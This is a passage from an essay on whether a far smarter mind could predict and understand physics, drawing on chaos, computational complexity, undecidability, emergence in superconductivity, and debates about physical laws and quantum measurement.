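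Rule 15 is easy because an even number of steps moves the whole pattern to the right, here by 48 places. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn. They made no progress on rule 30. Stephen Wolfram, who numbered these rules, considers rule 30 computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to predict it than to run it. The models kept improving on rule 54 as training continued, because the rule produces gliders and other regular shapes among the apparent disorder.

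The three laws are about equally short, and a mind with enough power could simply run any of them. Large-scale concepts help a limited mind with rule 54, but rule 30 had none for these models to learn. So how much a smarter mind would gain from such concepts depends on which law it is studying.

### When more power means less structure

Finzi and colleagues then tested whether more computing power can reduce the structure a model needs. They again used rule 54, and compared a model that had to predict the final row directly with a looped model that could work through the rows in between.

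With little computing power, the direct model did better. As computing power increased, its predictions improved and its epiplexity rose, presumably because it was learning to recognize more kinds of glider and what happens when they collide. Past a certain point, the looped model suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the looped model had learned to apply the basic rule over and over, which takes a very short program and no knowledge of gliders. They infer this from the measurements, since epiplexity counts bits of structure but doesn't show what those bits describe.

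This is the possibility that the section began with, in miniature. It also raises an awkward question about understanding. If we identified understanding with the amount of structure learned, the weaker model would understand rule 54 better than the stronger one. On Wilkenfeld's account the stronger model would come out ahead, since it gets better predictions from a shorter program. Neither answer seems entirely right. The stronger model has found the actual law, which is a real achievement, but it may not be able to tell us what happens when two gliders meet except by running the case. Someone who knew both the law and the gliders would understand more than either model. (Finzi and colleagues offer epiplexity as a way to choose training data, not as a theory of understanding.)

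They also warn that a drop like this is uncommon. With Rule 54, a model can find a very short law and has enough computing power to run it. They expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data.

A glass of water illustrates the same point, even if we already know the laws. It contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules. A computer that updated a billion billion molecules per second would need about three months to update each of them once, and molecular simulations typically need about 10¹⁵ rounds of updates for each second of motion. So a mind could be vastly more powerful than ours and still be far from able to do without concepts like pressure and vortex for everyday matter. It would probably have more such concepts than we do, and it might use them to predict details that we treat as noise.

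### Superconductivity after the laws were known

In 1929, Paul Dirac wrote that physicists now completely knew the laws behind a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry. He said the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to equations much too complicated to solve. He hoped for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complicated atoms without too much computation.

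A faster computer does little to remove this difficulty. In quantum mechanics, an electron's spin has two basic states, and an exact description of many spins generally needs a number for every combination of these states. For 300 spins, that is 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a small piece of metal contains over 10²⁰ electrons.

Superconductivity was one of the hardest consequences of these laws to work out. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911 that mercury loses all its electrical resistance when it is cold enough. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how this follows from the behavior of electrons and atoms 46 years later (Schmalian, *Failed theories of superconductivity*, 2010). Nobody had quantum mechanics for the first fifteen of those years. But in *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson counts about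 thirty years in which physicists had every fundamental law they needed and still couldn't explain the effect.

Many of the best physicists tried to explain superconductivity. In 1932, Ralph Kronig suggested that the electrons lock together into a rigid crystal, which slides through the metal as a whole. Felix Bloch and Lev Landau each proposed that a current flows in the metal's state of lowest energy. Bloch then proved that this is impossible for electrons that obey the usual equations. If they were all drifting one way, a slight push the other way would lower their energy. People also credited him with a second "theorem", that every theory of superconductivity can be disproved. Werner Heisenberg and Feynman failed too. Because quantum mechanics had quickly explained ordinary conductors and magnets, Schmalian concludes that physicists needed conceptually new insights to explain superconductivity.

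The new idea in 1957 was that electrons form pairs, even though they repel each other. As an electron passes through the metal, it pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly closer together. The atoms are heavy and move back slowly, so a region of extra positive charge remains for a moment and attracts a second electron. In a cold enough metal, vast numbers of these pairs settle into a single shared state. To deflect an electron, an obstacle now has to break up a pair. This takes a minimum amount of energy that is rarely available at low temperatures, so the current flows without resistance.

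Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained superconductivity by leaving out most of the details of any real metal and keeping the part that mattered, rather than by solving Dirac's equations for every electron. *Microscopic quantum interference in the theory of superconductivity* (Cooper, 1973) describes their theory as applying to uniform materials in which the attraction between electrons is weak, a case that defines an ideal superconductor.

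Physicists trying to explain superconductivity needed experimental evidence as well as an idea. In 1933, Walter Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that a superconductor expels magnetic fields. A metal whose only unusual property was zero resistance would trap the field instead, so their experiment ruled out a whole family of theories. Schrieffer (1972), in *Macroscopic Quantum Phenomena from Pairing in Superconductors*, said that many earlier developments had made the theory of superconductivity possible. A mind that could calculate much better than people might have needed fewer of these hints.

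### Anderson's argument

Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including our bodies, but he denied that we could therefore reconstruct the world from those laws. He argued that scientists need new concepts at each new level of size and complexity, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the laws did.

One of Anderson's examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with three hydrogen atoms in a triangle and a nitrogen atom to one side. The laws are the same for both sides of the triangle. The nitrogen can pass through to the other side, which turns the molecule inside out, and this happens about 30 billion times a second. A state of the molecule that never changes has to combine both pyramids equally, so it doesn't have the shape of a pyramid. Someone who calculated only these unchanging states would never come across the pyramid, yet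 Anderson challenges his readers to predict how ammonia behaves without thinking of one.

Heavier molecules turn inside out more slowly, and in practice a sugar molecule never does. Large pieces of matter can therefore stay in arrangements less symmetrical than the laws that govern them. Anderson calls this broken symmetry and considers superconductivity its most spectacular example. He says such concepts become exact only for infinitely many particles, so he thinks nobody could derive them from the laws and a computer alone. The computer would first need the solution for infinitely many particles, which it could never finish computing, and someone would then have to apply that solution to a real, finite object.

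This argument is convincing for people and for any machine they are likely to build, but weaker for a mind with no limits on calculation. A real piece of lead contains a finite number of electrons, and a mind that could solve the equations for exactly that number wouldn't need to consider infinitely many. It could predict that the resistance would vanish without using the concept of electron pairs.

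But it would then be in the same position as the Martians. Lead, tin and mercury differ in almost every detail, and a mind that calculated each separately might not notice that they lose their resistance for the same reason. Physicists who had the concepts also found new effects. Anderson says that Brian Josephson probably would not have discovered the effect named after him, which occurs when a thin barrier separates superconductors, if he hadn't understood broken symmetry in superconductors.

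The magnetic flux through a superconducting ring also gives direct evidence that the pairs are more than a convenient way for people to think. The flux can change only in equal steps. If electrons carried the current singly, each step would be *h*/*e*, where *h* is Planck's constant and *e* is the electron's charge. In 1961, experimenters found steps half that size, *h*/2*e*. The *Press release* (1972) for the Nobel Prize lists this effect among the discoveries that confirmed the theory. A mind that calculated the motion of every electron would get the right step for any ring it considered, but it wouldn't know where the 2 came from unless it noticed that the electrons were acting in pairs.

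## Limits on calculation and prediction that bind every mind

No mind made of matter could track every atom, as Laplace's intelligence does, or follow every electron around a ring, as the mind in the superconductor example does. Some of the obstacles are mathematical, so greater intelligence would not remove them. Any of these obstacles can stop a mind from using the laws to get answers, but it is less obvious whether they also stop it from understanding the laws.

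### Errors that grow tenfold a day

A simple rule is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drop whatever stands before the decimal point, and repeat. Starting from 0.3141592, the next numbers are 0.141592, 0.41592 and 0.1592. Each step removes the first decimal digit, so someone who knows the starting number to only seven digits knows nothing about its value after seven steps, which depends on the eighth digit onward. A far more intelligent mind with the same seven digits could not predict that value either.

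Physicists call a system chaotic if small uncertainties in it grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. Heninger and Johnson point out that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on local climate records.

Suppose the errors in a forecast grow tenfold each day, and the forecast is worthless once its temperatures are wrong by 10 degrees. Thermometers accurate to a tenth of a degree then give two days of useful forecasts. A third day requires thermometers accurate to a hundredth of a degree, and a tenth day requires a billionth. Measuring a million times more finely buys only six more days. (Errors in real forecasts grow more slowly than this, but the same arithmetic applies.)

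The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics also limits how precise the measurements can be. For a 170-gram billiard ball, the uncertainty in where it will be one second from now is at least about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is much smaller than a proton. But balls are round, so a small error in where one ball hits another becomes an error in direction, and the error in position then grows as the balls roll apart. If each collision makes the error ten times larger, then after fifteen collisions on a frictionless table it is about 2.5 centimetres, and nobody can predict whether the next collision will happen.

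Errors in a chaotic system can also grow very slowly. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses centuries ahead, but an error of 15 metres in Earth's position today would grow to the distance between Earth and the sun in 100 million years.

This limit rests on the assumption that no mind has exact data. It does not apply to Laplace's intelligence because Laplace assumed that it knew the exact state of the world. Knowing the exact laws helps a little by removing one source of error, but measurements, rounding and outside disturbances still introduce others.

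Statistical predictions are often still possible. Nobody can predict the eighth digit in the example, but for almost every starting number, about a tenth of the steps will land between 0.3 and 0.4. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such regularities. They also describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics become unpredictable. In one, the statistics drift chaotically over time. In the other, the system can settle into quite different kinds of behavior, each with its own statistics, and which one it settles into depends unpredictably on how it starts. Some patterns may remain even then. In many turbulent fluids, for instance, swirls one-eighth the size of others carry roughly a quarter as much energy per kilogram.

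Nozick's Martians predict the Dow Jones index from physics alone, but chaos in the brain may limit how far ahead they can do so. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether this chaos amplifies atomic uncertainty enough to change what a broker decides to buy. If it does, the Martians could not know the closing figure days in advance.

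Chaos limits prediction but not understanding. We seem to understand the rule for digits fully, and part of understanding it is knowing why the predictions fail.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

Even with exact data, a calculation may take too long. One example is finding the lowest energy of a spin glass, a material whose atoms act as tiny magnets. In a simple model, each atom points up or down. Some neighboring pairs have less energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, in a random mixture. If three atoms form a triangle and every pair has less energy when pointing opposite ways, at least one pair must still point the same way. To find the lowest energy of the whole material, one must work out which pairs to leave in their higher-energy arrangement.

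A system of *n* atoms has 2ⁿ arrangements. For 100 atoms, a machine that tried a billion billion arrangements per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A machine a million times as fast would finish in about two weeks. But each extra atom doubles the work, and twenty doublings multiply it by slightly more than a million, so the faster machine would also need about 40,000 years for 120 atoms.

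If the atoms form a cube and affect only their immediate neighbors, a clever mind can go through the cube layer by layer instead of trying every arrangement. For each possible arrangement of the current layer, it has to remember only the lowest energy that the layers behind it could have. For a cube ten atoms wide, this takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Even then, a million-fold speed-up would only increase the width it could handle from ten atoms to about eleven.

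If the atoms lie in a flat sheet with no outside magnetic field, a much faster method exists. In 1982, Francisco Barahona proved that the three-dimensional problem is NP-hard, so most researchers think no fast method exists for it. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) uses puzzles to explain the question behind the term. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, as a completed sudoku can. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

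So the spin glass problem is hard unless P and NP are the same class. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers suspect they are different, but nobody has proved it.

In October 2026, AI models disproved a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* switches satisfies every condition on a list, where a condition might be "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Under the hypothesis, the worst cases of 3-SAT take at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed number *c* greater than zero. OpenAI released a disproof by one of its models on October 26, and Anthropic announced a nearly identical one within hours. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną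 hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both companies' models had found their proofs on October 16.

The disproof is an algorithm that runs in subexponential time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the running time were 2 to the power √*n*, for example, a million-fold speed-up would take us from 10,000 switches to 14,400, rather than to 10,020. That running time is only an illustration, and Geekweek describes the real algorithm's practical effect as very limited. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but it is strong enough to refute the hypothesis, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains.

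Many researchers had built on the hypothesis. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that the result could affect about 50 of his papers (NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*). Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. But Impagliazzo says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain how they thought of it. The episode shows that some limits that seem to bind every mind may only reflect what people have thought of so far.

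The new algorithm is still too slow to put 3-SAT in P, so whether P equals NP remained open as of December 5, 2026. In June, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), that he did not expect a proof from people or machines in his lifetime. By late November, his colleague Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). He was reacting to a series of results that included AI proofs, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. But Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP will probably need new approaches (РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*).

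The algebraic result limits a calculation that physicists do. For a two-by-two table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables give longer sums, and only the determinant has minus signs. When identical particles that don't affect one another pass through a device, the amplitude for where they come out is roughly a determinant for electrons and a permanent for photons.

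The minus signs make the determinant much faster to calculate. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, so one can turn most of the entries into zeros. For 50 electrons this takes about 40,000 multiplications. The same method doesn't work for permanents, and a standard method for 50 photons takes more than 10¹⁵ steps. The new proofs establish that no method built from additions and multiplications can reduce the number of steps for the permanent to a fixed power of *n*. The two laws are equally simple and equally easy to learn, but the consequences of one take far more calculation to work out.

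A smarter mind might use a quantum computer, which should help a great deal with Dirac's difficulty about electrons because it can simulate other quantum systems directly. But it would not help this much with every problem. In November, Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, announced an AI proof of a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) describes the result as showing that a quantum computer needs some mathematical structure in a problem to gain an exponential advantage, at least if one measures speed by how often the computer reads the data.

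Limits on computing time probably restrict understanding too, though indirectly. A short proof is easy to check but can be very hard to find, and searching for proofs of a given length is itself an NP problem. If P differs from NP, there is no fast general method for finding short explanations, even ones a student could follow in an hour. The limit would then apply to discovering an explanation, not to understanding it afterwards. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that the computational resources a task requires matter for philosophical problems such as logical omniscience. This seems right for logical omniscience, because someone who would need 40,000 years to derive a consequence of the laws does not know it in any useful sense.

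### A faster method and proof that it is the best

Mathematicians rarely manage to prove exactly how much computation a problem requires. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models did so for matrix multiplication, which physicists use constantly (Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics consists largely of matrices). A matrix is a grid of numbers. The product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices has *n*² entries, each a sum of *n* products, so the textbook method takes *n*³ multiplications.

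In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be split repeatedly into blocks and multiplied the same way, so the number of steps for *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power of about 2.81 instead of 3. By 2024, others had lowered this exponent to about 2.371. Many mathematicians hoped it would turn out to be exactly 2, and Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted this "because it's beautiful". The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries.

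In October 2026, OpenAI published methods for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in which the number of operations grows as *n* to a power as close to 9/4 as one likes. On November 24, it published a proof that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions aren't counted. For two matrices with 10,000 rows each, that is at least 500 million, compared with a trillion for the textbook method. This minimum applies at every size, but the matching method comes close to it only for extremely large matrices, so the result won't make computers faster.

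The proof goes through a task that seems unrelated, checking several separate lists for repeated entries. A network can do this by sorting each list and comparing neighbors. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, explains that a matrix method with an exponent below 9/4 would let one compress many of these networks into one. The compressed network would be smaller than any network for the task can be, so no such matrix method exists. Kasanmascheff also reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, but this contradicts the theorem that Lean has checked. (The Lean version covers methods that don't use division.)

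Two outside researchers, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, then noticed a result in the paper that OpenAI had not announced. One step gives a lower bound on the number of logic gates in any circuit that checks a list for repeats. The number must grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had sought such a bound since the early 1970s, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Lean has not yet fully checked that step. Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed its significance. So it is possible to derive an important result and use it correctly without recognizing its importance, or at least without announcing it.

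No mind can beat the limit on matrices when it does exact arithmetic on arbitrary entries. A mind that accepts approximate answers, or knows that most of the entries are zero, may need less computation. The limit restricts calculation but also adds to understanding, because someone who knows the theorem knows why searching for a lower exponent is pointless.

### Processes without a shortcut

Strassen found a method that takes less work than the obvious calculation. Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no such shortcut exists for them.

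Some processes do have a shortcut. In the cellular automaton called rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbors is on now. Working out one cell's state after 1,024 steps by applying the rule one step at a time takes about a million updates. But two steps of the rule are equivalent to applying it once to the cells two places away on either side, four steps to the cells four places away, and so on with each doubling. The cell will therefore be on after 1,024 steps if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away is on at the start.

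Wolfram found no shortcut for predicting rule 30, which Finzi and colleagues' language models also failed to predict, and he thinks there isn't one. His general reason is that a process in nature is itself a computation. Some processes, such as Conway's Game of Life, can imitate any computer. If a mind could always predict such a process much faster than it runs, the mind could also outrun every computer, including the one it was using to make the predictions, which is impossible.

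In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some computations cannot be replaced by much shorter ones that give the same result. So irreducible processes exist, but the irreducibility of a particular process like rule 30 is still a conjecture. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the *n*th cell in rule 30's central column takes at least about *n* steps. Irreducibility also concerns exact details, and larger patterns may still allow a shortcut, as gliders do.

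An exact formula may not help either. In 1912, the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman published a solution to the three-body problem, which people often say nobody can solve. The problem is to find the motion of three bodies that attract one another by Newton's law of gravity. Sundman's solution is an infinite series, and adding up enough terms gives the bodies' positions at any time as accurately as one likes. It works as long as the system has some angular momentum, which prevents all three bodies from colliding at once. When only two collide, their speeds become infinite, so Sundman replaced time with another variable in which the motion passes smoothly through the collision. He then mapped all of the past and future onto the interval between −1 and 1.

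This squeezing makes the series converge slowly. The sum 1 + *x* + *x*² + … slows in a similar way as *x* approaches 1. At *x* = 0.5, ten terms come within 0.1 percent of the total. At *x* = 0.999, ten terms give only about 1 percent of the total, and it takes about 6,900 to come within 0.1 percent. In Sundman's series, later times correspond to values closer to 1. The astronomer David Belorizky estimated in 1930 that matching the accuracy of astronomers' tables would take at least 10^8,000,000 terms. A computer that calculates the three bodies' motion in small time steps is far quicker.

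Sundman's series doesn't help much with understanding either. Nobody can look at its terms and see whether one of the bodies will escape, whereas the effective potential of a single planet shows this at a glance. Around 1890, Henri Poincaré had already learned more about three bodies by studying the geometry of their orbits, which is how he came across chaos. So an exact solution can be of little use for prediction or understanding.

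Whether irreducibility limits understanding depends on what understanding means. If it is the ability to guess consequences quickly, as Feynman held, nobody can fully understand an irreducible process, because nobody can guess its details quickly. De Regt requires only knowing the process's characteristic features, and a mind could know many of those. It could also know why there is no shortcut to predicting the details, which seems worth understanding.

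### Questions that no procedure can settle

Some problems cannot be solved even with unlimited time. The Game of Life can contain a universal computer, so a method for predicting whether any given pattern on an endless board will ever settle down could also predict whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "it stops", the program runs forever, and if the answer is "it runs forever", the program stops. Either way, the procedure is wrong about this program. The proof holds regardless of speed or memory, because it assumes only that a Turing machine could carry out the procedure.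 If Deutsch is right about the physics of computation, a Turing machine could carry out any procedure that a physical mind could.

In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf found the same kind of limit in quantum physics. A quantum system's spectral gap is the energy it needs to move from its lowest-energy state to the next one up. As a piece of material gets larger, the gap may stay above some fixed positive value or shrink toward zero. Cubitt and his colleagues proved that no procedure can start from the forces between neighboring particles and decide, for every possible material, which of these happens as the material grows without limit.

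They did this by inventing materials whose lowest-energy state holds a record of a Turing machine at work. The particles lie on a flat grid, and the digits of one number in the description of the forces between them encode the machine's program. Whether the material has a gap then depends on whether the program ever stops.

The mass gap in Yang-Mills theory, which is still unproved, is a similar quantity. The 2015 theorem doesn't imply that nobody can settle it, because the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all materials. Physicists have proved that some particular materials have a gap. Cubitt and his colleagues also point out a harsher consequence. For any consistent set of axioms of the kind mathematicians use, there are particular materials for which the axioms imply neither that there is a gap nor that there isn't one. A mind could add new axioms, but they would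 still leave the question undecided for other materials.

Fluids can also act as computers, at least in theory. In 2021, Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow without viscosity, in a specially curved three-dimensional space, that simulates a Turing machine. The digits of a particle's position encode the machine's tape, and they shift as the flow carries the particle around, much as they do in the rule that multiplies by ten. Whether the particle ever reaches a certain region depends on whether the program stops. Unlike the vortex that OpenAI published in September, this flow never breaks down. Unlike with the weather, exact data would not be enough, because a mind that knew the particle's position perfectly would still have no general way to tell whether it will reach that region.

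One objection is that real systems are finite. Water consists of molecules, so a particle's position can't store an endless tape. A Game of Life board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has 2^1,000,000 possible arrangements, so it must eventually repeat one, and an observer who waits long enough will see the repeat. Similarly, one can in principle calculate the gap of any finite piece of material.

This reply is correct, but it often replaces an impossible calculation with one too long for anyone to finish. The observer of the board might have to wait up to 2^1,000,000 ticks. Studying small pieces of a material doesn't always help either. In 2018, Cubitt and several colleagues described model materials whose properties change abruptly once a piece exceeds a certain size. That size can be enormous, and smaller pieces show no sign of the change.

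So undecidability hardly restricts what anyone can predict about a particular lump of matter, beyond the limits already set by the amount of computation required. It may restrict understanding more. Anderson thought that concepts such as broken symmetry become exact only for infinitely many particles, and the theorem applies to infinite materials. No mind can have a method that correctly sorts all such materials into those with a gap and those without. A smarter mind could presumably find ideas that settle many cases we can't, but there would always be more cases that required another idea.

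## Questions the laws do not answer

A mind that had worked out every consequence of the laws would know how a ball falls from any height, but not whether anyone had dropped one. It also wouldn't know why the laws are as they are, and it might still be unsure what they describe. More intelligence could help with some of these questions, but others require observation, and a few may have no answer.

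### What three pictures of an apple can show

In his short story "That Alien Message", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He added that it might need only one frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that this is wrong or at least misleading.

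titotal grants that the first few frames would teach such a mind a great deal. From two of them it could work out that a red patch is a solid object turning in three dimensions, since points near the middle of the patch shift more than points near the edge. From three it could see that the apple speeds up. After that, each new frame adds less.

Newton's theory also requires every mass to attract every other, but a video of two falling apples seems to count against this, because both fall at the same rate and neither visibly moves toward the other. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but the argument still holds.) A gentle breeze pushes several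 billion times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the mind would have to suppose that something off-screen is about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. A simpler guess would be that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

The evidence that favored Einstein's theory over Newton's is even harder to get from a webcam. Mercury's orbit, for example, turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in the post's pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity. A mind that inferred general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about how they were made.

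A defender could reply that Yudkowsky claimed only that the mind would consider general relativity. Einstein's equations might plausibly look about as simple as Newton's to a mind that had already explored most of geometry, but that mind could consider the theory without having reason to believe it.

Even a mind that had the exact laws would learn little from watching the apple fall. On a planet of mass *M* and radius *R*, objects near the surface fall with an acceleration of *GM*/*R*². If the mind knows the apple's size, it can measure this acceleration, but a planet with twice Earth's radius and four times its mass would give the same number. It could tell the two planets apart by measuring the acceleration at different heights. On Earth, gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million for each metre of height, and on the larger planet by half as much. The mind could use the laws to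 work out which measurement it needed, but it would still have to make that measurement.

Chen's strongly deterministic laws would be an exception, since they permit only one history of the universe. Even then, a mind inside that history would have to look around to find out where and when it was.

Physicists can sometimes turn an initial condition into a consequence of the laws. Very distant parts of the sky have almost the same temperature, although in the simplest account of the early universe light had no time to travel between them. One could just accept that the universe started out uniform. According to the theory of inflation, however, the universe briefly expanded at an exponential rate, so everything we see comes from a region small enough for its temperature to have evened out beforehand. But inflation also needs an initial condition, so it replaces one question about the beginning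 with another. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 percent of 1,675 respondents thought inflation the best explanation for the uniform temperature. It also reports that 68 percent took "big bang" to mean only that the universe evolved from a hot, dense state, which leaves open whether time had a beginning. Anyone could answer the online survey, so the respondents are not a random sample of physicists.

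### Why these laws and not others

Whether there is a reason for the laws depends partly on whether they govern events or, as philosophers in Hume's tradition hold, only summarize them. David Lewis developed the summary view in *Counterfactuals* (1973). A true description of the world can be simple but leave out nearly everything, or it can list every event and be extremely long. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities in the description that best balances simplicity and information.

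The Game of Life shows how these views differ. A universe could consist of one glider on an endless, otherwise empty board. A glider never has more than five cells on, so no cell ever has six neighbors that are on. Under Conway's law, an off cell with six such neighbors would stay off. Under a slightly different law it would turn on, but this universe's history would be the same. If laws govern, there is a fact about which of the two is in force, and even a mind that saw the whole history could not discover it. On Lewis's view, the law is whichever rule summarizes the history best, and there is no further fact to discover.

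If laws govern what happens, one can still ask why this law is in force and what it is for a law to govern anything. Tim Maudlin, who defends the view that laws govern, takes them as basic and does not try to explain them by anything else. A deeper law might explain the ones we have, but one could then ask why the deeper law is in force.

On Lewis's view, the laws hold because the events make them true, but he doesn't explain why the events fit a short description. If nothing makes dropped balls fall alike, it looks like an enormous coincidence that they do. His view also seems circular, because physicists use laws to explain events, so the events can't also explain the laws. Barry Loewer answers that these are two kinds of explanation. The events make the law true, while the law explains a particular event by showing how it fits a wider pattern. This answers the charge of circularity fairly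 well, but does less to address the apparent coincidence.

On Lewis's view, what the laws are depends partly on simplicity, and what counts as simple may depend on who is judging. Lewis noticed that someone could invent a word that applies to everything in our world and to nothing in any other possible world. A short sentence using that word would then rule out every other possibility. To prevent this, he required the description to use words for natural properties, such as mass and charge. He also hoped that one description would be best by any reasonable standard. If none is, a smarter mind could agree with us about every event and still be right, by its own standard, to call different regularities the laws.

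A similar question is why the constants in the laws have the values they do. No current theory determines the mass of the electron, for example, so physicists measure it. Afshordi and colleagues asked respondents what explains these values, given that life might have been impossible if they had been slightly different. The most common answer, from 26 percent, was that they are brute facts that need no explanation. Another 20 percent favored a multiverse, in which the constants vary and observers can exist only where the values allow it. Sixteen percent favored some principle that sets the values, and 9 percent favored an intelligent designer.

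If the constants of nature are brute facts, a smarter mind would find no explanation for them. If a principle sets them, the laws that list them as separate numbers are incomplete. In a multiverse, the electron's mass would be a local fact, like Earth's distance from the sun. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a number has a deeper explanation. In 1596, Johannes Kepler explained why there were exactly six planets by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, between their orbits. Newton's laws later turned out to allow almost any number of planets at almost any distance, and astronomers found more planets, whose number is a result of the solar system's history.

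### What happens in a measurement

Quantum theory is the best example of a law that people can use without agreeing on what it describes. An electron's spin, measured along some direction, is always up or down. Before the measurement, the electron can be in a combination of both:

*a* |up⟩ + *b* |down⟩

The chance of finding "up" is |*a*|² and the chance of finding "down" is |*b*|². Between measurements, the state changes according to Schrödinger's equation, which is linear, meaning that the result for a combination is the combination of the results. Suppose a device reads "up" for a spin that is up and "down" for one that is down. For the combination, the equation then gives

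*a* |up, device reads "up"⟩ + *b* |down, device reads "down"⟩

But nobody has ever seen a device give both readings, so textbooks add the rule that a measurement makes the state jump to one of the two terms. John von Neumann set out both this rule and Schrödinger's equation in a 1932 book, and the basic mathematics has been settled since. The rules don't specify what counts as a measurement or explain why a device made of atoms should not just obey Schrödinger's equation.

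For the centenary of quantum mechanics, the journal Nature emailed more than 15,000 researchers and got over 1,100 replies. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) describes the results and the main interpretations of the theory.

| Interpretation | What happens when the device gives a reading | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copenhagen | The spin becomes definite because an observer, who stands outside the quantum system, measures it | 36% |
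| Epistemic | Only someone's information changes, because the state never represented anything else | 17% |
| Many worlds | Both readings occur, in separate branches of the universe | 15% |
| Bohmian | Particles had definite positions all along, and these determine the reading | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The state jumps by itself, because Schrödinger's equation is not exactly right | 4% |

Even respondents who chose Copenhagen disagreed about the wavefunction, the mathematical expression for the state. Among them, 29 percent thought it represents something real, while 63 percent thought it is only information about probabilities. Of all respondents, only 24 percent thought their favorite interpretation was correct, and the others called it adequate or sometimes useful.

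About 7 percent of the people Nature emailed took part, and they may care more about the subject than most physicists do. But Afshordi and colleagues also found 36 percent support for the Copenhagen interpretation, with 11 percent for many worlds. Copenhagen also came first, with 27 percent, in a 1997 poll of 48 people at a workshop, described in *Has Anything Changed?* (2025). *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) reviews several polls and concludes that the disagreement is stable. The dispute probably won't end when an older generation retires, since CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) finds a mixture of views at every career stage.

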